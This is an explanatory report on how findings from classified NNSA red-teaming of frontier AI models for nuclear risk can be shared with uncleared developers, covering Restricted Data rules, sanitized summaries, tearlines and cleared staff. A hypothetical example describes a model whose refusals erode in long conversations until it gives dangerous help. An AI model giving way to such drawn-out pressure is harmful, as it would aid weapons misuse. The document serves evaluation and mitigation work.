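# How Classified Nuclear Risk Findings Reach AI Developers Who Lack Security Clearances

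## Why a developer cannot simply be told what classified nuclear testing found

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop nuclear weapons and the materials for them from spreading. According to the department's web page *AI* (June 2025), NNSA also leads the government's evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) for nuclear and radiological risk. These evaluations test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Some of this work has to happen in classified settings because experts judge the model's answers against secret information.

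When a classified test finds a problem with a model, the people who could fix it are engineers at a private company, and most of them hold no security clearance. These engineers may therefore have to fix the problem even though no one is allowed to describe it to the company.

### What the tests involve

A presidential memorandum of October 2024, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, instructed the Energy Department to build up rapid, systematic testing of AI models, mainly through NNSA. The tests were to draw on secret weapons information and classified threat intelligence. They were to include automated evaluations, which put a prepared set of questions to a model and score its replies, and red teaming, in which human experts try to draw out a harmful answer by any line of questioning.

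By then, NNSA had already started testing Claude, Anthropic's model family. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, November 2024) reported that the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and planned to continue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. It did not disclose the results. The arrangement may not have continued. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology.

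Classified testing has spread to other developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models with the companies that make them, has signed agreements that support it. According to NIST (2026), developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide.

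A company can do only part of this work alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports testing the model on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and another 87 that required expert or hands-on knowledge. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it had used no classified information, so it could not assess certain steps of weapons development, and it thought a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement. AI developers have also discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, and VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) tentatively attributes this to a belief that progress requires access to secret information.

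### Restricted Data and who may read it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. Federal regulations define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, the material that can fuel a weapon), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has since removed from the category. Most American secrets are classified because an official decided they should be, but new information that fits this definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification has ruled on it.

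That covers a great deal of information, so the department narrows it with presumptions. Basic science, most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons are presumed unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are presumed to be Restricted Data. Under the eCFR, when making a new ruling, the director must also weigh how widely known the information already is, whether it would help terrorists or a hostile state, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information cannot be classified. Once information is Restricted Data, though, it remains so until an authorized official declassifies it. It does not expire, and a leak does not declassify it.

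These definitions are broad enough to cover a transcript of a chatbot conversation. They include information in any physical or electronic form, and the rule binds anyone who generates something that might be Restricted Data. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can even classify information that a private party produced without a government contract, though the decision must be in writing and neither official may delegate it.

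A person needs a clearance to read Restricted Data. The Department of Energy calls this clearance an access authorization and issues it in two main grades, L and Q. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* likens the L to other agencies' Confidential and Secret clearances and the Q to a Top Secret clearance. The match is not exact, because the department considers Restricted Data more sensitive than other secrets and requires a Q for Secret Restricted Data. An engineer at an AI company who has a Secret clearance from earlier defense work would qualify for an L but still could not read Secret Restricted Data.

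A Q clearance does not by itself give its holder access to any particular document. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that specific information. Under *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, from Sandia National Laboratories, which serves NNSA, nobody gets access by virtue of office, position or clearance alone. The document also restricts clearances to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers regardless of what their employers are willing to arrange.

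Controlled unclassified information falls between secret and public. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as unclassified information that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Recipients need no clearance, but an agency that shares it outside the executive branch must follow federal rules on sharing agreements. If a contract is involved, the agency must also tell the contractor which information is controlled, who may have access and what the penalties for misuse are, according to guidance the Information Security Oversight Office issued in September 2026 (ISOO, 2026). Congress added a separate protected category for unclassified nuclear information to the Atomic Energy Act in 1982, out of concern about terrorism and about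 how much useful material was already public, according to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*. Anything specific about a finding that reaches a developer without clearances would have to be protected but unclassified information of this kind.

### What a finding contains

A finding consists of the tester's prompt, the model's answer, the expert's judgement of that answer and, usually, a score. Each of these can be sensitive for different reasons.

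Weapons experts draw on what they know when they write test prompts. If a prompt is based on Restricted Data or on intelligence about what some group is attempting, its wording may reveal that information. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards is also dangerous to share, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

A model's answer may meet the definition of Restricted Data by its content alone, even if the model learned everything from public text. Under the rule, open publications can contain information that is still classified, and any new document that draws on them requires a review. Until that review, the document needs protection at the highest level it might be given.

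The expert's judgement is the least obvious case and probably the most important. Suppose a model is asked eight times about an invented property of an invented "material Z" and gives a different value each time. A reader who cannot tell which value is right learns little from them. If a cleared expert then says that the fifth was correct, the reader has the secret, even though the expert supplied no number and used no classified document. A series of verdicts can also reveal a secret. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty replies of "right" or "wrong" can identify one possibility among about a million.

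The Energy Department has long barred people with clearances from commenting on classified information in open publications. Its *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a "comment" as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate such information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. People with clearances may read an article that contains a secret, and may pass it on if it bears no classification markings, but they must not annotate it to show which passage is accurate. Anyone who intentionally confirms such a point to an uncleared person, such as an NNSA expert who tells a developer "your model got this right," risks sanctions up to and including criminal penalties.

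Emphasis can reveal as much as confirmation. The same bulletin allows cleared staff to collect public articles on a broad subject such as nuclear weapons, but forbids them to limit the collection to articles that contain classified information, because the selection would reveal which information is secret. It also warns that an official who answers most questions but says "no comment" to one has answered that one too. An expert who told a developer to worry about one topic and forget another would disclose information in the same way. The developer also cannot ask for the official list of what is secret and work from that, because under the eCFR, even the unclassified parts of the Energy Department's classification guides may go only to people with a need to know.

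Secrecy still serves some purpose when a model will tell the same thing to any member of the public who asks, because that person cannot reliably separate the model's correct answers from its confident mistakes. Official confirmation would let them do so. The argument for silence is therefore strongest while models are erratic and weakens as they become dependable, since confirmation adds little to an answer that the reader already has good reason to trust. The bulletin does provide for cases where safety, public health or "other concerns" oblige the department to discuss classified information that has appeared in print, though any official confirmation then goes through separate security procedures.

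A score seems the least harmful of the four, and a single overall score on a long test probably reveals very little about weapons, though an adversary could still use it to choose which model to try. More detailed scores begin to reveal the judgements behind them. If a company submits ten answers and learns that six are right, then changes one and learns that seven are right, it knows that the original answer was wrong and the new one is right. Scores by topic also show where the experts think a model has become useful.

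### Harmless items that are secret together

Removing the secret sentences from a finding does not always make the rest shareable, because the regulation allows reviewers to classify a combination of items that are each unclassified. Classification by association applies when two or more unclassified facts, put together in a specific way, amount to a classified statement. Classification by compilation applies to a large number of similar unclassified items, which may become classified because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds something that the individual items lack.

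A set of test questions could be classified even if each question on its own is public. If experts chose three hundred prompts about an invented craft called "glass-folding" from many thousands because they cover the steps on which real glass-folders get stuck, the selection would reveal which steps those are, even if a student could have taken each prompt from a textbook. The regulation plainly permits reviewers to classify a set of AI test questions on this ground, but whether they have ever done so is not public.

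Reviewers often mark a document paragraph by paragraph so that a colleague can later remove the classified paragraphs and release the rest to a limited audience. A document classified by compilation never carries these markings, because no single paragraph in it is secret. Someone has to write a new, less complete document to release instead.

### The contrast with a bug report

A good software bug report gives the steps that reproduce the fault, describes what should have happened and often suggests a likely cause. The programmer repeats the steps to see the program fail, changes the code and runs a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. OpenAI's system card describes a benchmark built on this routine. The model receives the code from before the repair and the text of a software issue, including the reproduction steps and the desired behavior. Graders then apply the model's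 patch and run tests that the model has not seen.

Those hidden tests make the benchmark a little like the nuclear case, but the model is at least given a description of what is broken. In a nuclear finding, the prompt shows how to reproduce the failure, the answer is the evidence of it, and the expert's judgement explains why it matters. All three may be classified, and so may the test that would show whether a repair had worked. Reports of software security flaws are a closer comparison, since researchers commonly keep them from the public until a repair is ready. But those researchers tell the vendor, whereas a nuclear finding may have to be withheld from the AI developer, which is the vendor in this case.

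Anthropic describes the gap between a security agency and a private company as the hardest part of its work with NNSA, harder than the technical side. NNSA had to keep certain information classified, so it could not simply hand over its findings. Anthropic also had to protect its users' data, which meant it could not simply give the agency real conversations to inspect.

### From test to retest

The classification rules and Anthropic's account together suggest a path of five steps. It is a reconstruction and not an official procedure.

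1. NNSA tests the model in a classified setting and records the prompts, answers, judgements and scores.
2. Trained reviewers examine that record and decide what in it is classified.
3. Whatever may leave the classified setting is transferred to the developer in some usable form.
4. The developer makes a mitigation, which is any change meant to lower the risk. It might train the model to refuse, filter the training data, add a system that flags suspicious conversations, or restrict who can use the model.
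5. NNSA repeats the classified test to see whether the problem remains.

The review can be slow because reviewers work from written guides, and an unfamiliar kind of material may have no guide that fits. The question then goes to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the Director has 90 days from receipt to make a new ruling. Until then, everyone must treat the material as at least Secret Restricted Data, which keeps it from anyone without a Q clearance.

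A classified finding can inform a developer's work in three ways. NNSA can write a sanitized summary, which leaves out the classified content, for people without clearances. The company can employ cleared people who learn the finding and guide their uncleared colleagues without revealing it. Or the government can use what it knows to make a tool that the developer can use without learning the finding itself, such as the list of risk indicators from which Anthropic built a classifier in 2025.

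## Sanitized summaries and high-level scores

The clearest public account of what a developer receives is a single paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It has had a formal partnership with NNSA since February 2024 and does not publish the results. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance." These inform safeguards that the two develop together, but Anthropic does not say what the metrics measure or how specific the guidance is.

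The same document has more than ten pages on biological tests. In one trial, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic also looked at why the model failed, and distinguished gaps in its biological knowledge from weak long-term reasoning and from trouble using its tools. That diagnosis required reading the model's work. Anthropic keeps some of its biological results from the public too, but it has them itself, whereas it knows the nuclear results only from what its partners tell it. It has to rely on those accounts to judge the nuclear part of its threshold for stronger protections, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

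### Who can make a finding shareable

The Energy Department could declassify the information in a finding by deciding that it no longer needs protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department's Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security makes that decision for Restricted Data. A sanitized summary requires much less, because the information stays classified and a reviewer only has to confirm that the summary does not contain it.

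Reviewers called Restricted Data derivative classifiers do most of this work. They apply existing classification guides to documents in their own area of expertise and retrain every two years. Contractor employees can hold the role. These reviewers can classify a document or raise its level using either an official guide or an older document whose paragraphs carry classification markings, but they can lower the level only with a guide. They cannot declassify a document unless the department has given them that authority.

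They can remove marked paragraphs from a document to share it with a limited audience only if their own agency wrote it and an authorized person checks what is left. The rules do not require paragraph markings on Restricted Data, so NNSA's testers would have to add them to their transcripts to make this possible. A version for the public has to go to the Director of Classification or another official with delegated authority.

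Even a score alone may need a review. The rules require a review of output from a classified computer system that bears a Restricted Data marking, unless the output is a properly marked working paper or an already reviewed final product. A working paper that contains Restricted Data must be reviewed before it leaves the group that produced it.

The Code of Federal Regulations also recommends putting classified material in a separate addendum when it is important to simplify handling or to tell the public as much as possible. NNSA could write up its AI tests this way from the start, with a main report for the developer and an addendum for people with clearances. It is not publicly known whether it does.

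Under the department's presumptions, making a fact vaguer can be enough to make it unclassified. The department presumes that general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced are unclassified, but that details of the critical steps are Restricted Data. It also presumes that a broad range for the explosive yield of a past US test is unclassified, but makes no such presumption for the yields of particular weapons. This is presumably why NNSA can share high-level metrics.

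A developer who finds the summary too vague has little recourse. People with access to Restricted Data may challenge its classification, and their agency must give a first response within 60 days. Anyone else may propose that the department declassify something, but the proposal has to describe the information, which a company that has received only a score cannot do.

### Redactions and tearlines

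Redaction suits documents that the reader cannot reproduce, such as an old laboratory report, but an AI developer can run the model again. If NNSA blacked out an answer but left the prompt readable, an engineer could rerun the prompt and probably get something close to the missing text. The position of the black bars would then show which part of the answer an expert considered classified. NNSA would have to remove the prompts as well, which would leave little of the conversation.

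Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report for a wider audience. They call it a tearline because the shareable text in a paper report sat below a line where it could be torn off. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the governing directive, number 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, in September 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) connects the directive to the 2004 intelligence reform law.

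A tearline gives the substance of a report without its sensitive sources, methods or operational details. Its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. ODNI lists eight kinds of information that agencies may leave out, including counterintelligence, covert action and anything that identifies a source. A tearline may still be classified, since ODNI's directive calls for a lower classification only "when possible." But raw reports of domestic threats that name specific people, targets, places or methods of attack must come with an unclassified tearline.

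Tearlines fit the nuclear case badly in one respect, because they are supposed to hide the source of information while preserving its substance. A typical tearline might warn a power company about an attack without identifying the informant who revealed it. With an AI test, everyone already knows the source, because NNSA asked the model, and the substance is the sensitive part.

Tearline procedures would transfer more easily. An agency that wants a tearline says who will read it and why, and may propose the wording. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal. By comparison, the Energy Department can take up to 90 days to make a new ruling on nuclear information.

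Tearlines about domestic threats must also rate the credibility of the source, even if the rating is only "undetermined," and include as much context about that credibility as secrecy allows. If the agency later changes its view of a source, it must tell the recipients. A developer would benefit from similar notice if NNSA's experts revised their view of an answer. However, the directive binds intelligence agencies and its request procedure is for them, so a company would need an agency to make a request on its behalf. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also required one of its officials to create standards or guidelines for making tearlines as useful as possible to readers.

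### One finding in five versions

Suppose NNSA tests a model on 100 topics, sorted into five categories of 20. The model gives dangerous help with only one topic, T, in category C. The testers hold ten conversations about T. In six, the model refuses at first but gives correct and useful help late in a long conversation. In the other four, it refuses throughout or gets the answer wrong. NNSA could report this finding in at least five ways.

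| Version | What the developer would read |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | All ten conversations, with the experts' notes on each answer |
| Redacted transcript | The ten conversations with the subject matter and the notes blacked out, but with the refusals and the number of turns still visible |
| Named topic | "The model gives useful help with topic T." |
| Broad category with a severity rating | "Category C: severity 3 out of 4." |
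| Pass or fail | "Fail." |

The full transcript shows what the testers asked, which answers were right and how the six bad conversations differed from the other four. An engineer can repeat the conversations and see the failure happen. The transcript keeps everything that was recorded, although the experts may have had reasons they did not write down. However, only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read it.

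A reader of the redacted transcript cannot tell which of the 100 topics is at fault or which answers were correct, but can see that the model refused early and gave way late. This weakness is in the model and has little to do with weapons, so an engineer could look for it on harmless subjects. The pattern is still sensitive, because it would also help someone who wanted to misuse the model.

Naming the topic has nearly the opposite effect. A reader who knows that the problem is topic T can study the public literature and write new questions, but may be unable to grade the answers without the experts' knowledge. The name leaves out the pattern and the fact that the model helped in six out of ten conversations, so an engineer who tries a few short questions might see only refusals and conclude that the model is fine. The name may also be the hardest part to release, since picking T out of 100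 topics shows where the experts see danger.

The category rating leaves 20 candidates for the reader, who does not know that only one of them is harmful. A company that restricted the whole category would block many legitimate questions. The reader does learn how urgent the problem is if NNSA explains the scale. Otherwise, a 3 could mean that the model helps a novice a great deal or that it helps an expert slightly. The rating's meaning also depends on what the testers compare the model with. Anthropic measures success in its own weapons-related tests against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. Without a baseline like that, a developer could not tell whether a worse rating reflected a more capable model or stricter testers.

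A bare "fail" shows only that the model crossed some line. The reader cannot tell which of the 100 topics was involved, or whether there was one serious failure or fifty. A bare "pass" can be just as uninformative, because it does not show how close the model came to failing. For its biological trial, Anthropic had decided that risk would remain acceptable if access to the model multiplied people's scores by no more than 2.8. Access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied them by 2.53, which is strictly a pass. Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger protections, so it released the model with those protections as a precaution. The company would have had much less reason for caution if an outside tester had reported only that the model passed.

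NNSA could combine some of these versions. A category rating with a note that the problem appears only in long conversations might be more useful than the name of the topic, and might reveal less about weapons. But a developer who receives the redacted transcript in March and the name of the topic in June can combine them to recover much of the original, so a reviewer has to consider everything the company already has.

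Anthropic's "high-level metrics" probably resemble the last two rows of the table, although the company does not say. Guidance could be more useful than metrics, because it can tell engineers what to do without stating what the testers found. For example, an engineer can follow the instruction "Be stricter with long conversations about category C" without knowing about topic T. The risk indicators that NNSA later supplied for Anthropic's classifier were more specific than high-level scores.

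### Sanitized warnings in cybersecurity

Nobody has published a measure of how useful NNSA's summaries are to developers. The closest evidence is a series of audits of Automated Indicator Sharing, a cybersecurity program. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, started the program in March 2016, after Congress passed a law to encourage the government and companies to share warnings. Participants receive machine-readable threat indicators, such as the internet address of a malicious server or the email address of a known fraudster.

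Many indicators come from companies and commercial sources, but some start out classified. Analysts removed the classified content from these by hand and emailed the rest to an unclassified system, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). The background that explained an indicator could stay classified, so a company might learn that an address was dangerous without learning why.

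The 2020 audit covered 2017 and 2018. The number of indicators had risen from nearly 180,000 in 2016 to more than 4 million in 2018, but the auditors found that their quality had not improved much. Of 17 participants who gave feedback, 11 said that the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, including six of the seven companies and five of the ten federal agencies. Six participants had to add information from other sources. Five called the program effective or helpful. In a 2017 audit, some participants had told DHS OIG that they often could not tell whether they needed to act on an indicator or it was just for their information.

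Sharing more indicators did not solve the problem. The agency reported that the program shared 12 million in 2020, a figure the auditors could not verify. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), which covered 2019 and 2020, participants still said that most indicators lacked enough context to act on. Some were false alarms that could lead a company to block harmless internet addresses. The intelligence agencies' inspector general had also found that much of the information did not explain why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

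For each of the two years, DHS OIG checked 30 classified and 30 unclassified indicators and found that the agency had classified all of them properly. So a review can protect secrets and still let through a warning that nobody can use. Whoever checks NNSA's summaries for classified content would need to check separately whether an engineer could act on them.

Later figures show that such a program can be fragile. According to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The number of indicators dropped to about 810,000 in 2022 after a federal agency stopped contributing. It recovered to 10.3 million in 2024, mostly because of a single company, which supplied 89% of the public feed. The participants who gave the auditors feedback found the program useful, but they were only ten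 of the 135 approached, and they did not include any who had already left.

GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* gives the program's founding law some credit, noting that organizations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share this kind of information. The law expired on September 30, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that day that the department would keep the system running regardless. Congress has since revived the law only through temporary extensions, and the current one preserves its liability protections until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

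The audits are imperfect evidence about secrecy because their samples were small and many indicators were never classified. DHS OIG blamed the missing context on participants who did not follow the agreed format, too few data fields, and too few staff. Better software and more staff might have fixed much of this without releasing any secrets.

An AI developer is probably in a worse position than these companies were. A firm that receives a malicious address can block it without knowing anything else, but a developer that receives only "severity 3 out of 4" doesn't know what to block. The six participants who found that their indicators contained too little information could look for more elsewhere, while a developer has no other source for NNSA's judgement of its model.

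NNSA could still supply some of the missing context without revealing a secret. In March 2022 the cybersecurity agency upgraded its system with new fields for context and a score for how well other sources supported an indicator. NNSA could similarly state which version of the model it tested and when, whether the safeguards were on, how many conversations the testers held, how often the model gave useful help and how confident the experts were. These details don't name a topic, but a reviewer would still have to check them, since the success rate for a very narrow test can reveal what the test was about. For a broad category, they would probably reveal little that is secret and spare the developer a good deal of guesswork.

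## Security-cleared staff at AI companies

If an AI company employs someone with the right clearance, NNSA can show them the prompts, answers and experts' notes that a sanitized summary leaves out, so at least one engineer knows what went wrong. Clearing an employee usually takes months, and the government must also approve the company.

### How an employee gains access

A government agency must sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, because it has classified work for them to do. For nuclear weapons information, the sponsor is normally the Department of Energy. *Personnel Security* (2022) sets out the department's conditions, which cover its own employees, contractors and consultants, and staff of other agencies, with special arrangements for a few outsiders such as members of Congress and state governors. A company that only volunteers its model for testing fits none of these groups.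 To get an employee cleared, it would probably need either to sign a contract with the department or to have the department hire that employee as a consultant.

The Department of Energy is not allowed to grant clearances to build up a pool of cleared staff or to prepare for unspecified classified work. So a company cannot have a group of engineers cleared in case NNSA finds a risk. It could reasonably request clearances for a few named people who will work with NNSA on a planned series of tests. But it has to choose them before anyone knows the results, so it may end up with a cleared specialist in training data when fixing the problem requires a specialist in classifiers.

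The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about their life, investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Before reading anything, the new holder signs a nondisclosure agreement, and someone must determine that they need to know this particular finding. They must read it in an approved secure room and, if it is an electronic file, on a computer system the government has authorized for secrets of that level.

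People who have held clearances before can get cleared faster. The Energy Department accepts background investigations and favorable decisions from other agencies, although a Top Secret clearance from another agency does not give access to Restricted Data. The department can also reapprove someone who gave up its clearance for administrative reasons less than 24 months ago, if their last investigation is under seven years old, they pass a drug test and no new concerns have come up. For an AI company, the quickest way to get a cleared employee is probably to hire someone who has just left a nuclear weapons laboratory.

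### The company's own clearance

An employer usually needs a facility clearance, which is granted to the organization rather than to a building, before its staff can do classified work. The employer's senior manager and the officer in charge of security must also hold personal clearances. A company whose employees read findings only at a government site still needs a facility clearance, but it does not need approved storage of its own.

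Part of the review concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. Officials check whether a foreign investor, lender or partner could direct the company or gain access to its secrets, and the company must disclose such ties on a standard form. Contractors complain about the form in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), which record officials and contractors discussing these rules. One question covers any agreement with a foreign person, and contractors said that answering it takes months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals. They also have only 30 days to report a significant change.

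A large AI developer with overseas investors and customers in dozens of countries would have a lot to disclose, and a new round of funding could mean another report. Foreign money doesn't necessarily disqualify a company, since the government can accept arrangements that keep foreign owners away from classified work. But newcomers find the process hard to follow, and MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026) lists the changes that companies want in the official handbook on it. A company can also lose money for mistakes after approval because, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 904*, the Atomic Energy Act requires the department's contracts to provide for lower payments if a contractor breaks the rules for protecting Restricted Data.

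Getting a secure room accredited can take longer than any other step. Contractors told the committee that it takes 12 to 18 months, which they attributed to a backlog at a single accrediting organization. Approval of a classified computer system is faster, averaging 64 days for systems that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees. Congress has set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own. The biggest AI developers are presumably too large to qualify, but they could send their cleared staff to read findings at a national laboratory.

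### How long clearance takes

The most relevant official figures, which the Information Security Oversight Office published with the minutes, cover the Energy Department's contractors. A first investigation and decision at the Top Secret level, which a Q clearance requires, took an average of 153 days in one month of 2025 and 187 in another. At the Secret level, which corresponds to an L clearance, the monthly averages ranged from about 93 to 110 days. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

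More recent figures for the defense industry include the slowest cases. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reported from the committee's next meeting, in September 2026, that a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average and a Secret clearance 197. The Top Secret average included 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision that followed. Investigations have become much faster, and part of the delay has moved to the decision stage. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* puts investigations for the highest-risk positions at 60 days, down from 157, on the older measure that excludes the slowest cases.

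All of these statistics call for some caution, because GAO, the congressional auditor, found inaccurate or incomplete clearance data for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that some time at the start of the process wasn't measured. Still, a company that started the clearance process only after hearing of a problem could expect to wait around half a year before a newly cleared employee could read about it, and might well have released another model by then. Refusal is a much smaller worry than delay, since a Pentagon official told the committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

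### What a cleared employee can do with a finding

The hypothetical model described earlier gives dangerous help with only one topic, T, and does so in six out of ten conversations, after first refusing. A cleared employee who reads the transcripts can tell whether the answers would greatly help a novice or only slightly help an expert, which may not be clear from a severity score. The company might delay a release in the first case but not in the second.

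The employee can also choose a mitigation that suits the cause. If the model seems to be repeating a few documents from its training data, the company can filter them out before training its next model. If the model is working out the answer from general physics, filtering will do little, and the company will have to rely on refusals or a classifier. In this case the obvious place to start is the model's behavior in long conversations.

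The employee can ask the testers about details the transcripts will leave out, such as whether the company's usual safeguards were switched on and whether anyone tried the same questions in a fresh conversation. NNSA's experts know weapons and the employee knows the model, so they can catch each other's mistakes. For example, a tester might conclude that a certain phrase got the model to answer. An engineer would know that the model's replies vary between attempts, and would ask the tester to try the phrase another twenty times before anyone designed a fix around it.

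The employee cannot take most of this back to the office. Software companies normally record the reason for every change in a ticket that many colleagues can read, and a cleared employee cannot write a classified reason there. They also cannot copy the transcripts to the computers that train the model, or show them to the uncleared engineer who will make the change.

Putting classified information on an unapproved system by mistake could be expensive. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, when this happens at a contractor under DCSA's supervision, the government agency that owns the information decides whether the company may clean a contaminated drive or must destroy it. On a training cluster, copies could spread to many drives before anyone noticed. A model trained on the transcripts might also have to be treated as classified, which would prevent its release to the public.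 So even a company with cleared staff can't use the most direct fix, which is to train the model on the conversations in which it failed.

### An instruction that reveals no secret

The cleared employee can neither name topic T to a colleague nor say which answers were correct, but they could probably give an instruction like this:

"Refusals seem to weaken in long conversations. We should measure how often the model refuses the forty harmless practice topics we trained it to refuse, at the first message and at the thirtieth, and close the gap before we release it."

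Suppose the colleague runs this test and finds that the model refuses 97% of the time at the first message and 71% at the thirtieth. The colleague then adds long conversations to the training data, which raises the second figure to 96%. Classification seemed to rule out an ordinary bug report like this one, which involves only harmless topics. The company measured the percentages itself, so no one can learn anything about NNSA's classified test from them.

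The employee should still have a trained reviewer approve the wording beforehand. A colleague who knows that NNSA tested the model last week may guess where the instruction came from, and would then learn of a way to wear down the model's safeguards, though nothing about weapons. NNSA might therefore want the company to limit who sees the instruction.

This works because the weakness is general. If the model had refused reliably on everything except T, testing it on the practice topics would have revealed no problem. The employee might then have had to ask a colleague to tighten limits on T's entire category, without being able to explain why the limits were worth turning away legitimate users.

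### OpenAI's cleared researchers

OpenAI has described work for cleared employees in two public announcements. One of them, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), says the company agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three nuclear weapons laboratories share. For the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations from researchers with security clearances. By August 2025, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

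These researchers advise on what the laboratories do with the model. OpenAI did not mention that they would also receive reports of what the public might do with it, but the company expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The researchers would be natural recipients of a finding because they already deal with weapons laboratories, but they would need a separate need-to-know decision to read one.

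The second announcement, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), covers the use of its models on classified Pentagon systems. Cleared engineers will help the government use the models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop." OpenAI presents these staff partly as an extra assurance that the Pentagon will not use the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also expects its researchers to help improve the systems over time, so some of what they learn on classified networks may shape later safeguards. The announcement does not mention nuclear test results, and a Top Secret clearance for Pentagon work would not permit anyone to read Restricted Data.

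Other developers may end up with similar staff, because OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. In *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration also invited AI developers to describe what they could offer for building and running AI in classified settings. It wants help with its own mission, including developing nuclear weapons faster and improving nonproliferation work. If such contracts multiply, AI companies will employ more people who could lawfully read a finding, though the government will have cleared them for contract work. Assigning a few of them to receive findings as well would take far less time than clearing new people.

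### Whether to clear more people

In its March 2025 submission on the government's AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the industry (Anthropic, 2025). The request appeared in a passage about protecting AI companies from spies and thieves. Anthropic also wanted classified and unclassified channels through which companies and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats, including malicious use of models. Anthropic did not mention nuclear test results, but a classified channel for misuse warnings could presumably carry those too.

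The example of topic T shows how clearances can help. Someone who has read the transcripts can find a general weakness that no score would reveal, and can then give colleagues who haven't read them work to do on it. In the same submission, Anthropic also urged the government to build its own team of people who understand both national security and AI. Such a team could write better guidance without anyone at the company needing a clearance. But government experts would know less about how a particular company trains its models, and the company would still have to take their advice on trust.

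However, a company that relies on cleared staff depends on very few people. If its only cleared engineer resigns, it loses the one person who remembers why a safeguard exists, and because it is barred from clearing reserve staff, it can't easily find a replacement quickly. Cleared employees are also now vetted continuously, with automated checks that raise alerts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported contractors' complaints that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs.

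Citizenship narrows the choice further. The Department of Energy can grant a foreign national limited access in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills that a specific mission urgently needs and no qualified citizen is available. A leading AI researcher might qualify, but the department could show them only what the United States is prepared to release to their home country, which is likely to be very little for weapons information. A company may therefore have to give the job to someone other than the person who best understands the problem.

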